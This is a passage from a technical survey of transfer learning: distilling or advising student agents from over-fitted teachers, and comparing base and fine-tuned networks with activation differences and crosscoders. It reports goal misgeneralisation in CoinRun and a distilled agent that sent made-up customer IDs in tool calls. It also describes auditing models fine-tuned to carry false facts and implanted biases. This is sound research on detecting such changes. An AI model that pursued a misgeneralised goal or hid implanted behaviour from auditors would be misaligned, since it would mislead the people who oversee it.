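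The system also shortens what the student trains on. It keeps the three or four teacher moves that the student finds least likely, and the same number of the student's own moves that it is most likely to repeat. Zhang and colleagues compared this with calling the teacher after every failure and training on complete attempts. They used two standard training methods, DPO and SimPO, which make the teacher's attempt more probable relative to the student's failed one:

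| Tasks and training method | Solved, full teaching | Solved, selective | Teacher calls, full | Teacher calls, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB (125 tasks), DPO | 37.5 | 40.5 | 87 | 65 |
| MiniWoB (125 tasks), SimPO | 44.5 | 40.5 | 76.5 | 63.5 |
| TimeWarp (150 tasks), DPO | 41 | 39 | 105 | 76.5 |
| TimeWarp (150 tasks), SimPO | 50 | 46 | 97.5 | 77 |

The student solved 30 and 14 tasks without any teaching, while the teacher solved 84 and 73. Selective teaching cut calls by 22.6% and the student's training computation by 52.1% on average. Its success rates fell in three of the four comparisons, though Zhang and colleagues call them comparable. Even with selective teaching, 28 of 66 calls in one MiniWoB run produced nothing usable, compared with 41 of 87 without it.

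Checking whether the teacher can do the task rules out a teacher that fails in both settings, which the value test does not do. This check is practical here because each task is short and has a clear outcome. In a long game, the system would need a record of whether the teacher can succeed for every kind of state.

Other projects train the adviser and leave the advised agent unchanged. In *AdviSD* (2026), a small model reads the conversation before each step of a larger one and writes either a piece of advice or a marker that it has none. The larger model receives the advice for that step only, and the advice is not added to its history. Training on the final reward alone would give equal credit to every decision in an episode, including decisions to give no advice. *AdviSD* therefore adds a form of self-distillation, in which a copy of the adviser receives feedback from the finished episode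 and the adviser learns to match the copy's probabilities without that feedback.

Unlike the students in the games, the advised model can ignore the advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) finds that it follows most advice fully or in part. The same study compared two advised models on research questions that required web searches. One improved most when given suggestions about what to search for, and the other when told to answer with the evidence it already had.

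## How each method copes when the teacher has over-fitted

An over-fitted teacher plays its own task well, so its score there doesn't reveal the over-fitting. Some agents over-fit in what they perceive. For example, a network trained on one Atari game may learn to recognize that game's ships and missiles and little else. Others learn a habit that earned reward throughout training for a reason that no longer holds.

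*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of such a habit in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which requires getting past enemies and obstacles. During training the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them as if it had a different goal.

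The score can look respectable even then. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, presumably because the coin often lay in its path. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in the source task can prevent over-fitting. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. Other habits take more variety to prevent. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using the corner as its guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

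The actor and the critic can also learn different things. In CoinRun, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a particular place in the level. A method that uses the teacher's critic to decide whether to follow its policy may therefore be checking one over-fitted component against another.

### Seven students and a locked door

Campbell and colleagues compared seven transfer methods in the locked-door world, with ten runs of 500,000 steps for each. They tested three versions of fine-tuning, two forms of distillation (kickstarting, and reward shaping with the teacher's critic), and advice that fades over time, with and without the introspective test of whether the teacher's values still hold. The table gives the average reward. In the last column, the agent also received a penalty whenever it left the best path to the key or the goal.

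| Student | After 125,000 steps | After 500,000 steps | After 500,000 steps, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective advice | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Kickstarting | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Fading advice, unfiltered | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Reward shaping | 0.23 | 0.65 | −0.68 |
| Fine-tuning, input layers copied | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| From scratch | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning, input layers copied and frozen | 0.24 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
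| Fine-tuning, all layers copied | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

The student with a complete copy of the teacher learned almost nothing in the main version. It began with a strong tendency to head for the locked door, so it was unlikely to find the key, and without any reward it had no signal to change its behaviour. Penalties for leaving the path provide such a signal, and with them the same student reached 0.35. The student that copied only the input layers did about as well as one trained from scratch. In this world, the damage probably came from the actions the teacher had learned to take, not from how it represented the maze.

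Kickstarting and both kinds of advice coped much better, and in the main version they differed only modestly. Campbell and colleagues write that introspective advice raised the reward by 66% and unfiltered advice by 48%, but their table gives 79% and 60%. By the same calculation, kickstarting raised it by 74%.

Reward shaping did badly once there were penalties, and its score did not improve in the second half of training. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the student never became independent because the shaping term doesn't fade. In theory the term leaves the best policy unchanged, but that doesn't guarantee a student will find it within 500,000 steps.

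The methods differ more clearly on the harder target, where the agent has to get from the bottom rooms to the top ones. Kickstarting, reward shaping and unfiltered advice all did substantially worse than before. Introspective advice still gave a modest improvement, though its results varied more from run to run. Campbell and colleagues report these results only as training curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

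Introspective advice also helped two students whose networks differed from the teacher's. One was deeper, with more than four times as many weights, and the other had a different design. Plain fine-tuning could not have transferred the teacher's knowledge to either. Both students did better than training from scratch, though the gain was smaller than for a student with the teacher's design.

### From Air Raid to ten other games

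For their larger test, Campbell and colleagues trained a single teacher on Air Raid, an Atari shooting game, and transferred it to ten others. Eight of these look and play somewhat like Air Raid. Ms. Pac-Man and Pitfall are very different. Each method had four runs of 10 million steps per game, and the percentages compare its final score with that of a student trained from scratch:

| Method | Games improved | Worst change | Median change | Best change | Worst change without Pitfall |
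|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective advice | 9 of 10 | −10% | 4.6% | 99% | −10% |
| Kickstarting | 8 of 10 | −21% | 3.6% | 43% | −7% |
| Fading advice, unfiltered | 7 of 10 | −48% | 5.4% | 93% | −7% |
| Fine-tuning, input layers copied | 5 of 10 | −33% | 0.7% | 31% | −9% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers copied | 3 of 10 | −90% | −3.0% | 73% | −22% |
| Reward shaping | 3 of 10 | −93% | −3.9% | 72% | −57% |
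| Fine-tuning, input layers copied and frozen | 0 of 10 | −95% | −66% | −7% | −95% |

The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from its table of average scores. Scores in Pitfall are just below zero, so percentage changes there mean little. The student trained from scratch averaged −4 and the fully fine-tuned one −78. The ordinary formula would make that a fall of 1,850%, so Campbell and colleagues must have used another scale for this game. Five of the seven methods had their worst result in Pitfall. Introspective advice has the mildest worst result only if Pitfall is included. Without it, kickstarting, unfiltered advice and one version of fine-tuning all do slightly better. Pitfall is also counted among the nine games in which introspective advice improved on training from scratch, although the two scores there are the same to the nearest point.

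Every method except the frozen one got its best result on Carnival. Introspective advice doubled the score, and even full fine-tuning raised it by 73%. Campbell and colleagues take this as a sign that Carnival calls for much the same actions as Air Raid in much the same situations. Across the ten games, introspective advice tended to help less when the new game's screens differed more from Air Raid's, but this difference explained only about a third of the variation in how much it helped.

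The frozen network is the best evidence that the teacher's perception was over-fitted. When Campbell and colleagues froze the input layers copied from the Air Raid teacher, the student did worse than one trained from scratch in every game, usually by more than half. When they let training change those layers, the median student did about as well as one that started with random weights. The comparison didn't include a student with random frozen layers, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from Air Raid's features and how much from freezing itself.

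This is nearly the reverse of the gridworld result, where copying every layer was far worse than freezing the input layers. An engineer who doesn't know whether the teacher's perception or its choice of actions has over-fitted can't tell in advance which layers not to copy.

Campbell and colleagues proposed the method that came out best, and they gave it more runs than the others. For each game, they ran it four times at each of three thresholds and reported the best threshold's average, while every other method had only four runs. Suppose the threshold made no difference and single runs of a game typically varied by 10%. An average of four runs would then vary by about 5%, and the best of three such averages would be about 4% too high on average. The method's median gain was 4.6%. The true variation differs from game to game, but a bias of this size would be enough to account for the method's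 small lead over kickstarting.

The runs were also too short for training to finish, as Campbell and colleagues acknowledge, so the results mostly show which students learned fastest. In Carnival, the student with introspective advice had stopped improving by 5 million steps while the one trained from scratch was still improving, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

None of the fine-tuned students used the retention methods that helped so much in NetHack. Those methods might have helped where the student forgot something useful, but they would probably have done little for the fully copied student in the gridworld, whose problem was a habit it kept.

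### Better teachers, worse advice

The most informative later comparison comes from Deng, Campbell and colleagues, whose method lets the teacher advise only in states that look familiar to it. In one of their gridworlds, the goal is always somewhere in the upper-left room in the source task, but it can be in either that room or the lower-right room in the target task. The teacher can therefore learn "go to the upper-left room" instead of "go to the goal", much like the agent in CoinRun.

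The experiments varied how well the teacher had learned its own task and measured the change against training from scratch, over ten runs. In the jump-start method, the teacher plays the opening of each episode and then hands over to the student. The handover comes earlier as the student improves.

| Teacher's proficiency | Filtered advice | Unfiltered advice | Jump-start | Kickstarting | Fine-tuning |
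|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 46.1% | 6.1% | −3.2% | 17.5% | −32.2% |
| 70% | 31.2% | 17.0% | 24.8% | 14.2% | −104.3% |
| 45% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 15.9% | 21.5% | −80.6% |
| 15% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 22.9% | −110.5% |

Unfiltered advice and jump-start gave their worst results with the most proficient teacher. Both gained more from a teacher at 70%, by a margin larger than the measurement uncertainty. Kickstarting shows a similar but weaker pattern, and Deng and colleagues conjecture that a barely trained teacher keeps more general behaviour, which suits a changed task. Only filtered advice gave steadily better results as the teacher became more proficient. More training in the source task made the teacher's knowledge more useful in the familiar room but more harmful in the new one, so it helped only students that could separate the useful knowledge from the harmful.

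In the fine-tuning column, only the ordering is safe to use, because reward in this world can't fall below zero, so a loss of more than 100% can't be a plain change in reward. Deng and colleagues also froze the network's image-processing layers during fine-tuning, which was the weakest choice in Campbell and colleagues' Atari games. Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned student started well because it already knew the upper-left room, then stopped improving. Deng and colleagues think that unlearning the old habit for the new room also damaged the skill it still needed in the old room.

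Deng and colleagues ran each method five times in their cooking game. Fine-tuned students often got stuck with poor policies, and unfiltered advice became unstable in the more complicated of the two kitchens. They did not tune any of the methods for this game. In the gridworlds, they tried eight settings for jump-start and six for kickstarting, and none matched their own method.

They also reran introspective advice in their version of the locked-door world. With the original settings, they reproduced its large gain over training from scratch, but unfiltered advice also beat training from scratch. The original schedule gives most of the advice early. When they replaced it with a slower, linear decline, their own method stayed clearly ahead of training from scratch, but neither kind of advice did.

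Timing seems to be the reason, because the introspective test relies on a copied critic that is still learning the target task. Deng and colleagues measured how often the test approved advice in states where it would help and in states where it would not. The test began to distinguish the two only when the student was more than halfway through training. When they delayed the advice to give the copied critic longer to learn, about half of the settings beat training from scratch. The best setting gave no advice for the first quarter of training.

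Part of the gain that Campbell and colleagues reported therefore came from phasing out the teacher's advice early. Their results fit this, since fading advice without a filter came close to introspective advice in the easier gridworld and had a higher median in Atari. The results from the harder gridworld remain the best evidence for their filter.

How quickly the teacher withdraws also matters under the older rule of a fixed advice budget. Deng and colleagues found that, unless the familiarity filter was strict, students under this rule often did worse than they would have with no teacher, because the teacher gave too many suggestions early on. Early advice does no harm when the teacher has mastered the student's own task, but when the teacher has over-fitted, it takes up time in which the student would have found out what has changed.

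Other recent tests are narrower: Alinejad and colleagues did not compare CADENT with fine-tuning or advice. Ordinary distillation was unstable in their warehouse task, where the teacher had learned in a 6-by-8 layout and the student worked in a 10-by-12 one with the stations rearranged. None of these comparisons included fine-tuning with a retention method, so it is still unknown how a well-protected fine-tuned student would compare with a well-advised one.

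### Averaging many distilled students

In all these tests, the teacher faces a different task. The case for distillation is stronger when the task stays the same and only the level, maze or starting position is new. Earlier researchers had noticed that a new network trained to copy a trained agent sometimes does better than that agent on levels that neither was trained on.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two explanations for why distillation can improve generalisation. Igl and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a reinforcement-learning agent's experience and value estimates keep changing as it learns, which can have lasting effects on the network, while a distilled student learns from fixed targets. Lyle and colleagues (2022) showed that learning values from the agent's own later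 estimates makes the learned function less smooth, so that similar states can get very different outputs. A distilled student does not learn values this way. Weltevrede and colleagues object that the smoothness explanation accounts for the benefit only indirectly and that the fixed-target explanation lacks a solid theoretical basis.

Their own explanation relies on symmetry. For example, a robot arm may have to move its hand to a target in the middle of a table. If someone moves the arm's base round the table and turns the whole arm with it, the right joint movements stay the same. So if the teacher was trained from only four base positions, 90 degrees apart, a good student should treat every other position as a rotated version of one of those four.

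Weltevrede and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a student can fall short of the best possible policy in new positions:

$$J^{*} - J_{\text{student}} \;\le\; K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

$J$ is the expected discounted reward. The final policy averages the outputs of $N$ distilled students, each with different random starting weights. $\kappa$ measures how far the worst-covered new position is from the nearest one in training. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on things like the network's design and the training data, and $K$ depends on how sharply rewards, movements and actions can change between similar states.

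Averaging more students lowers the $1/\sqrt{N}$ term of the limit, because each student makes its own errors in unfamiliar positions and these partly cancel. Averaging can't remove the errors that all the students share because their training left out the same states. Only training on more varied states reduces that part of the limit.

For rotations with four training positions, no new position is more than 45 degrees from a training one, so $\kappa = 2\sin(22.5°) = 0.77$. The table lists this alongside the results of an experiment with a simulated arm, averaged over 20 repetitions. Every version scored 1.16 or 1.17 in the training positions.

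| Base positions in training | $\kappa$ | Students averaged | Reward in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |

Both predictions hold, but varying the training positions helps more here than adding students. One student trained on eight positions did better than a hundred students trained on four.

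The extra variety can also come from the existing training levels. In a second version of the task, the arm's starting pose also differed between the four training positions. Weltevrede and colleagues added recordings of the teacher starting from other poses in the same four positions, and the student's reward in new positions rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Randomly chosen poses worked as well (0.49) as poses chosen to complete the symmetry. This is useful because engineers seldom know a task's symmetries.

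The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The teacher must be perfect in the training positions, though it may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere, and the networks must be infinitely wide. The proof also requires $\gamma L_T(1 + L_\pi) < 1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $L_T$ limits how fast similar states can drift apart, and $L_\pi$ limits how much the student's action can differ between similar states. If states stay the same distance apart, $L_T$ is 1, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the student's actions could hardly vary. Few useful policies would meet this condition, so the bound is more useful as a guide to what helps than as a guarantee.

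Weltevrede and colleagues' test in a less convenient setting is therefore stronger evidence. They used a MiniGrid maze of four rooms with no obvious symmetry and an imperfect teacher trained for 8 million steps. The teacher averaged 0.92 in its training mazes and 0.74 in new ones. With one of the three sets of training states they tried, a single distilled student scored 0.72 in new mazes, and ten students averaged together scored 0.84. In that case copying alone gained nothing, and the improvement came from averaging the students.

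Varied states also helped. The most useful set came from having a separate exploring agent start each episode before the teacher took over. Collecting it took about 12% more steps than the teacher's own training. But the recordings had to show what the teacher would do. Students that imitated recorded moves did considerably worse when half the recordings came from the exploring agent, which earned no reward.

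None of this corrects a teacher that has learned the wrong goal. The argument holds only if the right action stays the same when the situation changes in the expected way. Moving the coin in CoinRun or locking a door changes the right action. If every recording shows the teacher running right towards a coin at the end of the level, ten students trained on those recordings will probably all run right wherever the coin is, and their average will too.

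### Habits the teacher hardly shows

Experiments with language models suggest that distillation can also make over-fitting worse. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that in on-policy distillation, the student learned as well from mathematics problems that the teacher had failed in all four attempts as from problems the teacher always solved. The student was therefore learning the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers.

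That way of reasoning spread well beyond the training problems when teacher and student came from the same base model. Students trained only on mathematics nearly matched such a teacher at programming. Weaknesses also spread. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science, and the student's science score fell below its starting point whether it trained on mathematics or science questions. Teachers from a different base model mainly affected the student's performance in the subject it trained on, and they passed on less. One such teacher was clearly stronger than a teacher that shared the student's base model, but it produced a much weaker student.

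The student can even end up with a habit that its teacher lacks. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, trained a teacher on a text game about household chores and distilled it into a model with 4 billion weights. They then tested the student as a customer-service agent, which has to talk to simulated customers and use software tools to look up and change their accounts:

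| Model | Customer-service tasks solved | Requests to the customer sent with a tool call | Conversations in which it acted too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 41.5% | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| Household teacher | 46.0% | 0.67% | 0.38% |
| Student of the household teacher | 6.6% | 94.3% | 55.8% |
| Student of household and customer-service teachers | 68.9% | 0.24% | 0% |

In a typical failure, the student asked for the customer's ID but called the look-up tool in the same message, using a made-up ID copied from the tool's instructions, so the customer never saw the question. In the household game, an agent learns about its surroundings by acting and never has to wait for anyone. Kong and colleagues think the student carried this habit into customer service, where only the customer could supply the information. The teacher had trained on the same game and still waited for customers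 to answer, so testing the teacher on customer service would not have revealed the problem.

Adding a customer-service teacher removed the habit, but this works only for tasks the engineer has foreseen. A student taught by the household teacher and a mathematics teacher still sent 25.6% of its requests together with a tool call. Some transfers between unlike tasks helped. A teacher that solved mathematics problems by writing code raised its student's success rate from 12.9% to 40.2% at household chores and from 41.5% to 51.0% at customer service.

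Kong and colleagues also tried to remove the harmful part of the household training itself. They scored each token the student wrote by how reinforcement learning had changed the teacher's opinion of it:

$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid H_t)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid H_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token and $H_t$ is the text before it. If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.30 before its household training and 0.03 afterwards, $\Delta_t$ is about −2.3. The distillation loss then excluded the 5% of tokens with the lowest $\Delta_t$, the ones the teacher had learned most strongly to avoid.

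In a shorter training run, this raised success at customer service from 11.5% to 29.9%. Leaving out a random 5% did not protect the student in the same way. Ignoring the markers that open and close a tool call did not either, and left success at 4.9%, even though the fault appeared in the tool calls.

The protection was incomplete, and the student remained well below its original 41.5%. It also solved 76.6% of the household tasks, while students trained with other rules for leaving out tokens solved up to 85.9%. The method requires a copy of the teacher from before its specialised training. Although the student trained only on household tasks, Kong and colleagues used tests on customer service to find that 5% was a good amount to leave out. An engineer who doesn't yet know the target task can't run such tests.

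## Inspecting a fine-tuned network

Fine-tuning leaves a complete record of the transfer, but the copied weights don't show which parts of the teacher's knowledge the student uses. Campbell and colleagues call this kind of transfer "largely uninterpretable".

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows what training changed, but not what the copied weights still do. In the easy version of the apple-fetching task, training moved the network's two weights from −1.2 and −0.6 to −1.76 and −0.32. An agent with only the changes, −0.56 and 0.28, as its weights would turn for home 70% of the time. The student does so 98% of the time and its teacher did so 95% of the time, so most of the skill comes from the copied weights, which the subtraction removes.

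In a large network, subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives zero for any weight that hasn't changed, whether it belongs to a skill that already suited the target task or to a part of the network that has no effect on that task.

Researchers therefore compare what the two networks compute, an approach they call model diffing. Most of this work concerns language models, where the "base model" corresponds to the teacher and the fine-tuned model to the student.

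### Differences in activations

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Julian Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), found that comparing these lists can reveal what a model trained on, even if the input is unrelated text. Their method works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record a middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
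2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all passages.
3. Translate the average difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and see which words come out.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests, and read the answers.

One model was trained on documents containing false facts about baking. Its difference from the original model translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added this difference while the model was responding to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to describe how to bake cakes.

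They tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts, bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. Another language model, GPT-5, acted as the inspector and had to work out what each model had trained on. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5:

| What the inspector had | Found the general subject (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
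|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects what the model does. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations $h_{\text{ft}}$ that lies along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with the same part of the base model's activations $h_{\text{base}}$:

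$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, but two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers take this as a sign of over-fitting, in which the model came to represent one subject all the time because every training document was about it.

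Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removes the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably. With equal numbers of both, the inspector's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In the smallest Llama model, the traces disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad training for conversation left few traces or none, so an inspector who finds nothing can't conclude that training changed nothing.

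### Differences in output probabilities

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the network's outputs before and after fine-tuning. At each position in a sample of ordinary text, it takes the raw scores, before the softmax, that both versions give every possible next token, and lists the tokens whose scores rose most. It then returns the tokens that appear on these lists most often.

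Raw scores reveal changes that would almost never show up in the model's writing. Suppose the most likely next token has a score of 10 and the score of "cake" rises from −2 to 1. The probability of "cake" is still about 0.0001, so the model will hardly ever write it. But a rise of 3 may be among the largest at that position, and if it recurs in thousands of passages, "cake" will rank near the top of the list.

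This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did in every training mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, with up to two ordinary documents per fine-tuning document. In models with implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

A variant groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

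The method would be less informative for a game-playing agent. Comparing two policies over the seven MiniGrid actions would show where the student's choices had changed, but seven actions are too few to describe why.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder describes the activations of both networks with one shared list of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that ideally stands for something recognisable, such as baking or refusing a request. The crosscoder takes in pairs of activations, one from each network, and learns to rebuild both from a few features at a time. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, write the standard version as

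$$z = \text{TopK}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_{\text{base}}\,x_{\text{base}} + E_{\text{ft}}\,x_{\text{ft}}\big)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{base}} = D_{\text{base}}\,z, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{ft}} = D_{\text{ft}}\,z$$

The matrices $E$ turn the two sets of activations $x$ into a score for each feature. TopK keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The matrices $D$ then rebuild each network's activations from the same scores $z$. Training adjusts all four matrices until the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ are close to the originals.

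Each feature $i$ then has two vectors, one for rebuilding each network, and their lengths show where the feature belongs:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

A value near 0 means that only the base network represents the feature, a value near 0.5 that both networks represent it about equally, and a value near 1 that only the fine-tuned network does. The crosscoder therefore shows which features training added, removed or left in place. This is the closest thing to a list of what the fine-tuned network kept.

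Comparing networks with a crosscoder takes a lot of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. It compared models with different designs, so the method could also suit a distilled student whose design differs from its teacher's. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning or on example answers.

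Standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Only a few features can be active at once, and a rare new feature does less to improve the rebuilt activations than a common shared one. Kassem and colleagues therefore reserve 80% of the list for features that may differ between the networks. They also add a loss that makes these features predict the difference in activations directly:

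$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{base}}) - (D_{\text{ft}} - D_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains only the scores of the reserved features. In all ten models the researchers tested, this version found features that changed the relevant behaviour when strengthened or weakened. The best older crosscoder found such features in six. To check for false alarms, the researchers compared a model with an identical copy of itself, and every reserved feature had an $R_i$ between 0.492 and 0.506.

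The base model normally rejected the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but adding the cake feature to its activations made it agree. It had never seen the documents containing this claim, yet its later layers could already act on the feature. The fine-tuned model inherited those layers and may use them in the same way.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, so a crosscoder may list an old feature as new. They add that finding a feature in a network doesn't show that the network uses it, even if both networks share the feature.

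### Differences between identical training runs

An identical copy is also an easy test, because two models trained in the same way with different random seeds already differ from each other. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much. They fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights to call software functions and repeated each kind of training several times. For each model, they recorded which features in one layer tended to be active together with which features in a later layer. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the share of pairs that they don't have in common:

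| Training | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the base model | Runs further from the base than any two runs were from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO (learning from preferred answers), 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Light reinforcement learning | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning made a clear difference, but a comparison with a single run would have exaggerated how much of it was reproducible. Reinforcement learning made no difference that the researchers could distinguish from variation between runs, although it had improved the model's score on the task. For DPO, the count fell from three runs to one, then returned to three as training grew longer. An earlier analysis had shown a steady increase, but this disappeared when the researchers repeated it on a single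 type of graphics processor.

They also prove a limit on what repeated runs can establish. If fine-tuning changed the model no more than a new random seed does, the base model would be like one more run. With $k$ runs, the chance that it would be the odd one out is then at most $1/(k+1)$. With four runs this limit is 20%, however large the measured difference, and lowering it to 5% takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 models with supervised fine-tuning, and all 20 passed the test.

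Even a reproducible difference may not mean that the model works in a new way. When the researchers disrupted the features whose links appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model's output changed 12 times as much, on average, as when they disrupted comparable random features. If training had created a new mechanism, these features should also have mattered more in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, relative to features specific to the base model. In two of three versions of the test they mattered less, and the third was inconclusive.

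### Old abilities, new timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied "thinking" models, which have learned to work through problems at length before they answer. They tried to rebuild the fine-tuned model from the base model, an approach that comes closer to measuring what the old knowledge still does.

They first sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model reason in that way when added to its activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while the thinking model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid uses the thinking model's activations to choose a category and adds that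 category's vector to the base model's activations.

If the base model already has the necessary abilities and has only to learn when to use them, the hybrid should do nearly as well as the thinking model. These are the percentages of problems solved on one mathematics test, for two thinking models built on the same base with 32 billion weights:

| How the thinking model learned | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Share of the gap closed |
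|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Imitating another model's reasoning | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, but the four such models in their results average 8%. The average reaches 11% only if it includes a fifth model trained in both ways.

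The hybrids for reinforcement learning needed a vector on only about 5–12% of tokens. With random vectors in place of the trained ones, two of them did worse than the base model. With randomly chosen categories, they closed only 20–28% of the gap. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to teach these models when to use abilities they already have, while imitation seems to teach new ones. However, the vectors may just be bad at capturing what the models trained by imitation learned. The thinking model also helps the hybrid considerably by deciding where to intervene throughout the answer.

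### Evidence from games and robots

There is much less evidence of this kind for agents that play games. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, built a network that produces a map of the parts of the screen it attends to. They trained it on one of two Atari games, Krull and Hero, and ran it on the other without further training. They report that the map carried over to the new game, but they support this with one figure and no measurements. Such a map also doesn't show how the network uses the information from those parts of the screen.

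Several studies compare representations before and after training. A common measure, centred kernel alignment, scores how closely two layers match in which inputs they represent as similar. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) applied it layer by layer to networks fine-tuned on recordings of simulated walking and running robots. Such a score can show that a layer has stayed the same, but not that the student's performance depends on it. One reason for caution is that, in a robot-arm student studied by Wołczyk and colleagues, the early layers partly returned to their old activity after the student had lost a skill and learned it again.

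*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured the usefulness of learned representations directly, by reusing them in 173 new tasks and comparing the results with an agent trained from scratch. With a common type of network, the reused representations began to do worse than that agent as the tasks became less similar to the original. This comparison shows whether a representation helped as a whole, but not which part of it helped.

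The strongest evidence comes from robot models that take in a camera image and a written instruction. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, intervened in five of them, and in one model without language, over more than 420,000 simulated episodes. All five represented the instruction internally, but this didn't mean they relied on it. With a blank instruction, one model's success on a set of object-moving tasks fell only from 99.2% to 96.0%, because the scene was enough to identify the task. On another set, where the scene didn't identify the goal, success fell from 98.8% to 12.0%.

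Grant and colleagues also recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while it performed another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the model π0.5 moved as it had in the first task, although its camera showed the second. Two other models did so in 52% and 57% of episodes. In tests with a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm after making the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. Inserting so many activations makes some repetition likely, but the result also fits the way these models fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. The models seem to have over-fitted to where objects were during training.

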